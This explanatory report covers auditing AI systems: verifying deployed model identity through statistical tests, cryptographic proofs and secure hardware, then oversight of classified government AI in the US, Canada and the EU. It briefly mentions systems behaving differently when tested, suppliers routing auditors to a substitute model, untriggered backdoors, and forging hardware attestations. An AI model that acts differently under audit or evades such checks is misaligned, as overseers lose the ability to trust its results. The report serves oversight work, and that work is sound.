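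Change records can show which version of a model an organisation approved, but it is harder to confirm that this version is producing the answers when the model runs on someone else's computers. A supplier might substitute a cheaper model, compress the original to save money, or send auditors' queries to a different model from the one customers get. Systems may also behave differently when they are being tested, so even the approved version can give unrepresentative results.

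**Statistical comparison** is the cheapest check. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the live service, collects several answers to each from both, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same model. Because individual answers vary, the test compares overall patterns. One common measure, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is:

D = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

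If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so D should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.50 between them. Then D is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.50) = 0.20. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 0.20 or more, the difference is significant at the usual level.

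Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this kind of test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, it typically had about a 77% chance of detecting various changes to a model. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Compression or different software could explain the differences, so they do not prove that anyone was cheating. The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which an auditor may not get if the model is private, and it would miss a backdoor that the prompts did not trigger.

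**Cryptographic proofs** give much stronger evidence without revealing the weights. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each answer, it can then prove that those weights produced that output from that input. The auditor can check the proof quickly, and faking one for a different model should be practically impossible. In the substituted-answer experiment, an auditor who required these proofs would have caught the company whenever it returned the answer to a different input.

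The drawback is computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang, in *zkLLM* (2024), needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, while the run itself would normally take seconds at most. Proving every answer from a busy service at that speed would be impractical, although newer methods may be faster. Spot checks are more realistic. If a company substitutes 5% of its answers and an auditor demands proofs for 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 15 hours. The company must commit to all the inputs and answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

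**Secure hardware** is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint of what it has loaded, and the auditor compares that fingerprint with the approved model's. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that this protection slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

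Auditors who rely on secure hardware have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its defences against physical tampering. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected systems, and that someone with such keys could forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it poses little danger to a company worried about outside hackers, but a more serious danger to an auditor who suspects the company that owns the server.

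Auditors have to decide what counts as the system, whichever method they use. A proof or signed statement that covers only the weights would still be valid after someone rewrote a chatbot's standing instructions or lowered a face-match threshold.

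## How are classified systems audited, and what gets in the way?

A system is classified when the law allows only people with a security clearance to know its data, purpose or workings. An intelligence agency might use one to search drone footage for threats, or to decide which travellers to question at a border. Outsiders can't send the system test cases, collect its decisions or look it up in a public register, so only people inside the government, or auditors they let in, can audit it.

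Governments employ people to audit classified systems. In the United States, inspectors general have examined how the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Energy Department, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) use AI in intelligence work. But their public reports and summaries cover policies, staffing and paperwork, and none describes a test of a model for bias or tampering.

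### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the central difficulty the "double black box" in a 2025 book of that title and an article for Just Security. Secrecy hides a system from the public, and the opacity of AI models hides its reasoning from the officials who use it and from anyone who oversees them.

Opacity and secrecy are each easier to deal with alone. Outsiders have learned a lot about opaque commercial chatbots by asking them thousands of questions. When a human officer makes a secret decision, an inspector with a clearance can read the officer's notes and ask for an explanation. But if a secret model flags a traveller with a score of 0.91, the public can't test the model, and the inspector may find nothing in the file except the score.

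Deeks proposes relying on people who can see secrets on the public's behalf: legislators, judges, agency lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Congress could pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, and set up a joint committee with a permanent expert staff. Agency lawyers could advise early on whether to use a model at all and what data to train it on. Deeks would also draw on foreign allies, state governments and technology companies, which often know something about secret systems and have some leverage over the agencies that run them. Deeks acknowledges that no single remedy will be enough.

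These stand-ins can help only if they understand what they are looking at. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of the book, Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, doubts that they will. Her sharpest objection is that the laws on notifying Congress, which Deeks wants to copy, are written for separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation that a president approves. A model that supports commanders in the field may run continuously. If it sorted a million messages a day and got 0.1% of them wrong, it would make 1,000 mistakes a day, too many to report to a committee one by one. Error rates for different kinds of message would be more useful to the committee, but someone would have to measure them first.

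Legislators may also not know what to ask about, since nobody has to tell them that an intelligence report came partly from an AI tool. Agency lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Deeks expects the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to demand training data and error rates, but Patel is not sure it would. Under one large program, which targeted nearly 300,000 people and organisations abroad in 2024, the court reviews the general rules and not the individual targets. Technology companies have little reason to act as a check, because they are selling AI to the agencies and lobbying against regulation.

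Whistleblowers can report only what they know, and the people who run a biased model may not know that it is biased. The only person who knows about a backdoor may be the one who planted it.

Patel's review also contains some evidence for Deeks's approach. Congress has required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some long-secret programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. Agencies could probably reveal more about their AI systems too, and preparing a public summary would make their own overseers look more closely.

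### Who can look inside

An inspector general audits and investigates a government body from within, with some legal protection from its leaders. Twelve inspectors general cover the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community. They can read classified material, and they report to Congress, often in both classified and public versions.

Inspectors general vary in how much access they have. NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) reports that the NSA cooperated fully over six months and did not try to delay or restrict access to records. Congress created the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community in 2010 to handle matters that cross agency lines. By law, this office has "direct access" to any information it needs, however secret. But according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026), it has no technical means of reaching most records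 outside its parent organisation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The inspectors therefore have to ask the agencies for records, and sometimes the unit they ask works closely with the people under investigation or is run by them. The office warns that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". It faced substantial delays between October 2025 and March 2026, but the details are in the classified version of its report.

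Incomplete records are a bigger problem for an AI audit than for many other investigations. An inspector who asks for a particular memo knows whether it has arrived, but one who asks for two million decisions may not notice that only 1.9 million came. The missing 5% could include most of the decisions about one group. The investigators at OpenAI faced the same risk with their first transcripts.

Private auditors can gain access to classified agencies too. Accounting firms have audited the finances of the NSA for the 2022 financial year and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for 2025. In each case the firm declined to give an opinion because it could not get enough evidence, and the inspector general published that outcome. An AI auditor's finding that it did not see enough to judge a secret system could also be published, since it would not reveal how the system works.

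### What the US audits examined

In December 2022, Congress ordered inspectors general to audit intelligence agencies' use of AI within two years. The law's main purpose was to speed up adoption. Auditors had to assess whether agencies were acquiring AI in good time, whether they were following official guidance, including ethical principles, and what was hindering "accelerated adoption". Congress did not ask them to find out whether the models were accurate, fair or secure.

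Three of the reports show the results of this: the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), and the Department of the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025).

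| | FBI and DEA | Energy Department | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in use for intelligence | The FBI was still counting its uses; the DEA's intelligence office had one tool | Tools from other agencies, with some of its own planned | None |
| How the auditors worked | Interviews, policies, and answers the agencies had given to other officials | Discussions and documents | Interviews and documents |
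| Legal provisions met | FBI 3 of 15, DEA 4 of 15 | 1 of 13 | 3 of the 7 that were its own responsibility |
| Provisions waiting for the Director of National Intelligence | 10 of 15 | 11 of 13 | 3 of those 7 |
| Tests of a model | None described | None described | Nothing to test |

Most of the unmet provisions depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who was supposed to issue policies on acquiring and using AI but had not done so when the auditors did their fieldwork. As a result, many of the auditors' criteria did not yet exist.

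Congress was not getting much information either. The 2022 law gave each agency until 21 June 2023 to report on its AI work. The Treasury's intelligence office was 33 days late, partly because two officials each thought the other was writing the report. The FBI and the DEA had sent nothing by September 2024, and the Energy Department's intelligence office was still working on its report that December. Deeks's plan depends on legislators receiving and reading such reports.

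The Justice Department's auditors came closest to addressing bias when they described the FBI's AI Ethics Council. A team that wants to use AI submits a form describing the purpose, benefits, risks and monitoring plans, and the council votes on whether the use meets ethical requirements. An FBI official told the auditors that national security systems had originally been exempt. Review would have been especially valuable for these systems because outsiders can see them least. The FBI extended the council's review to them in anticipation of new White House rules.

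Between January 2022 and July 2024, the council approved 20 uses, taking 40 days on average. A backlog formed in 2024 because the FBI paused most reviews while government policy was changing. By July, 17 proposals had waited an average of 173 days, and one had waited 302. Congress had asked about barriers to adoption, and the auditors treated the backlog as one. They did not review the council's process comprehensively, so their report does not establish what evidence of accuracy or fairness the council saw before it approved the 20 uses.

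### Tools that no auditor covers

The DEA's intelligence office uses its one AI tool to sort and summarise foreign reports about drugs. An intelligence agency outside the Justice Department built and vetted the tool. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could ask how the DEA used it but does not oversee the agency that made it.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's audit also had a gap, because it excluded AI that the department's national laboratories develop for other intelligence agencies, which pay for the work. Suppose a laboratory builds a tool for one agency, which then lends it to a second. The laboratory's auditors exclude the tool because the first agency paid for it, and the second agency's auditors rely on the first agency's vetting. Unless the first agency's own inspector general examines the tool, no independent auditor does, even though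 each audit stayed within its proper scope.

Congress created the office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for problems like this. Its earlier work on AI at its parent organisation led to several new AI provisions in the intelligence law for the 2026 financial year. But none of the 12 projects it had under way in March 2026 is publicly described as an AI audit, although one concerns a "sensitive" program that the public report doesn't identify. When two inspectors general disagree about who should examine something, the office can't impose a solution. It has asked Congress for the power to set binding procedures and name a lead.

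### The NSA evaluation

In 2022, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department jointly evaluated the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals. These are some of the most sensitive uses of AI in government. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is classified, though the notice announcing it also points to a copy in the office's reading room for released records.

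The NSA Office of the Inspector General published a short summary of an evaluation that found the NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its operations but needed to improve its inventory of AI tools and its requirements for documenting them. The evaluators made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

These are basic weaknesses, because auditors depend on both kinds of record. The summary does not mention error rates, differences between groups or tests for tampering. The evaluators may have covered these topics in the classified text, but the three recommendations concerned governance and collaboration.

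The Defense Department inspector general's later *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance and acquisition work (2024) also concentrated on management. It covers how the office developed AI strategy and policy and how it bought AI products.

### Canada's review

In Canada, a single body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), can examine national security work in any federal department, so it can follow a system from one agency to another. On 27 October 2025 it opened a review of how departments define, use and govern AI in that work.

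NSIRA announced its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) in a letter to the prime minister and 12 other ministers. It sent copies to the heads of the intelligence services and the police, and to bodies such as the food inspection agency. By law, NSIRA has full and timely access to all information the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material. The one exception is Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private discussions. If ministers had discussed a system's risks before approving it, the reviewers might not be able to read what they said.

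The letter also mentions access to systems and possible "independent inspections of some technical systems". This would go further than the methods in the three American reports, because reviewers with access to a system could run test cases on it. But NSIRA describes its aim as a baseline for later reviews, and the letter contains no findings because it opened the review. When NSIRA reports, readers can check whether it inspected any system and what it tested.

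### Clearances and secure rooms

An auditor of a classified model needs both technical skill and a security clearance, and few people have both. FBI staff told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that many people with the right technical skills can't pass the background investigation. The Justice Department's chief AI officer added that the department paid far less than similar private jobs. Both comments were about hiring people to build and run AI systems, but auditors come from the same small pool.

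People with clearances also need specially protected rooms to handle the most sensitive material, and the Energy Department's intelligence office was already struggling to meet demand for them. Congress had told the Director of National Intelligence to produce a plan by June 2023 for giving contractors from small technology companies access to such rooms. More than a year later, nobody had consulted the Energy Department's office about a plan. Small specialist firms might do good AI audits if they had access.

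### Isolated networks and old equipment

Agencies typically keep classified systems on networks with no connection to the internet. The FBI and the DEA work at three levels of classification, and FBI staff said moving data and AI tools between levels was complicated and needed extra money. An auditor has to get a new backdoor scanner approved and installed on the right network before running it. By then, attackers may have switched to a method the scanner doesn't cover.

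Auditors may also lack adequate equipment. The Energy Department's intelligence office had outdated systems that kept it from adopting new technology quickly. In 2024, the Treasury's intelligence office had computers that could not support AI and was still moving to a secure cloud service. Searching a large model for a trigger takes a lot of computing power, so an auditor in such an office might have to use a faster but weaker method.

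Isolation also cuts auditors off from the AI models that many of them now rely on. METR's investigators at OpenAI used one to help read the agents' messages. On an isolated network, they could have used only a model the agency had already approved and installed there. Without one, they would have had to read much smaller samples themselves.

### Suppliers' secrets

Agencies buy much of their software, and a security clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see a supplier's code. FBI staff said a commercial product may contain AI that the supplier hasn't mentioned. The FBI can be certain only if it receives a full list of the product's software components, which suppliers rarely provide. FBI staff could therefore be using AI that the bureau's ethics council has never reviewed. An FBI official was also concerned that suppliers don't have to have the models in their products independently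 tested.

The FBI has found a way around this for certain facial recognition technologies by working with NIST to test their accuracy. A public agency with technical expertise can test a commercial product on the agency's own data without learning how the FBI uses it. Such a test won't show how the product performs on the FBI's images, but it would identify a product that performs poorly in general, and other buyers could use the results.

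### Data that cannot leave, and findings that nobody can check

Two agencies can audit their systems carefully and still produce results that nobody can compare. Suppose one finds that its face-matching program wrongly matches 2% of strangers, and another finds that a different program wrongly matches 6%. The second program may be worse, or the second agency may have used blurrier pictures. Ordinarily someone would run both programs on the same pictures to find out, but neither agency can release its pictures.

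The agencies could agree on a third set of unclassified pictures and run both programs on it. If both then had an error rate of 3%, the original difference probably came from the pictures. They could also run the test where the data is held, as TrojAI did when it ran teams' detectors on sealed models and released only the scores. Someone would have to check that the scores didn't reveal classified information, but a few error rates are easier to clear for release than thousands of surveillance photographs.

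Audits of classified systems are harder to check because only another cleared team could repeat them. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the results of New York's hiring audits because employers had to publish their figures. Inspectors general review one another's offices, and in the six months to March 2026 the intelligence community's inspector general finished one such review and started another. These reviews check whether an office follows professional standards, so they would not normally reveal that a particular audit had reached the wrong conclusion about a model.

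### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Even an auditor with full access needs criteria to judge a system against, and much AI law does not apply to national security. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. For example, the Act does not cover a face-matching program that an intelligence service uses only against foreign spies, but if the police start using the same program to look for burglars, the Act covers that use.

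The EU AI Act covers many police and border systems but has special rules for inspecting them. Under Article 78, when police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The regulator can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it. A regulator with no cleared staff would be unable to read documents it has a legal right to see. The Act also puts the registration of police, migration and border systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

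This is still better than the position outside the Act, because the regulator is not part of the police force it inspects. Where the exclusion applies, each country's own law determines whether there is any outside inspection.

### US rules for national security AI

Many American rules for government AI also exempt national security systems, including the rules on AI inventories and on buying "unbiased" language models. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 partly filled this gap. According to Patel, it requires agencies to keep annual inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights or safety. These inventories can stay secret, but officials who oversee the technology must report each year to the heads of their agencies and publish unclassified versions of their reports as far as practicable.

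President Trump has since rescinded the 2023 executive order that called for the memorandum. Patel still described the memorandum's duties as current in July 2025, but auditors should confirm that those duties remain in force before using them as criteria.

More fundamentally, the executive branch writes these rules for itself. Deeks observes that nobody else has imposed substantive rules on its use of national security AI. An administration can change a rule it finds inconvenient, and auditors will then find that the agency complies with the new one. Some rules are also too vague to audit. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Patel notes that it gives no guidance on what "appropriate" means or who decides. If an operator approved a target four seconds after a machine suggested it, two auditors could reasonably disagree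 about whether that met the standard.

Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing for oversight offices, give their staff direct access to congressional committees, and require agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their inventories. She also considers whether to split the role of chief AI officers, who are supposed to both promote AI and ensure it is safe. Splitting the role would remove a conflict of interest, but a separate safety officer might learn about new systems too late.

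### Commercial models and Executive Order 14409

The US government also tests commercial models in secret. Here the public may eventually be able to use the model but can't see the test. President Trump ordered this arrangement on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

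1. Officials develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting other officials.
2. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners".
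3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

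The benchmarks measure a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. The order doesn't call for tests of bias or of how easily someone could hijack the model. Knowing that a model had gone through the process would give a bank no reason to think the model treated loan applicants fairly.

### What the government has withheld

Officials finished the framework for the voluntary scheme around the end of July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

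Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's argument that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release their products, without any legislation behind it. The order's text, however, makes the scheme voluntary. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what happens to a company that declines to take part.

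The government first released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October it withheld all 30 of the records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index:

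| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

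The government identified only one record, the draft order, as covering its legal authority for the scheme. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, but the index lists no terms of participation for it.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Benchmark questions lose their value once developers have seen them. The messages about trusted partners draw on companies' customer lists, and naming the partners might reveal to an attacker which organisations have early access to a powerful model.

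The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that it can't separate out any part for release. The pages may contain thresholds that would help an adversary, but a framework would normally also set out who makes each decision, how long the government has and whether a developer can object. It is hard to see how an attacker could use that information. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models' cyber abilities, so the government doesn't consider everything about such tests too dangerous to reveal.

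NIST's earlier agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They also left out other leading developers. The new scheme may cover more companies, but Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is still unknown which models it covers, who can see the framework, and whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. British testers, for example, might want the same early access.

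Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November. If a model from the scheme later helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the public could not tell whether the NSA's test had missed the danger, the threshold was too high, or the developer had never submitted the model.
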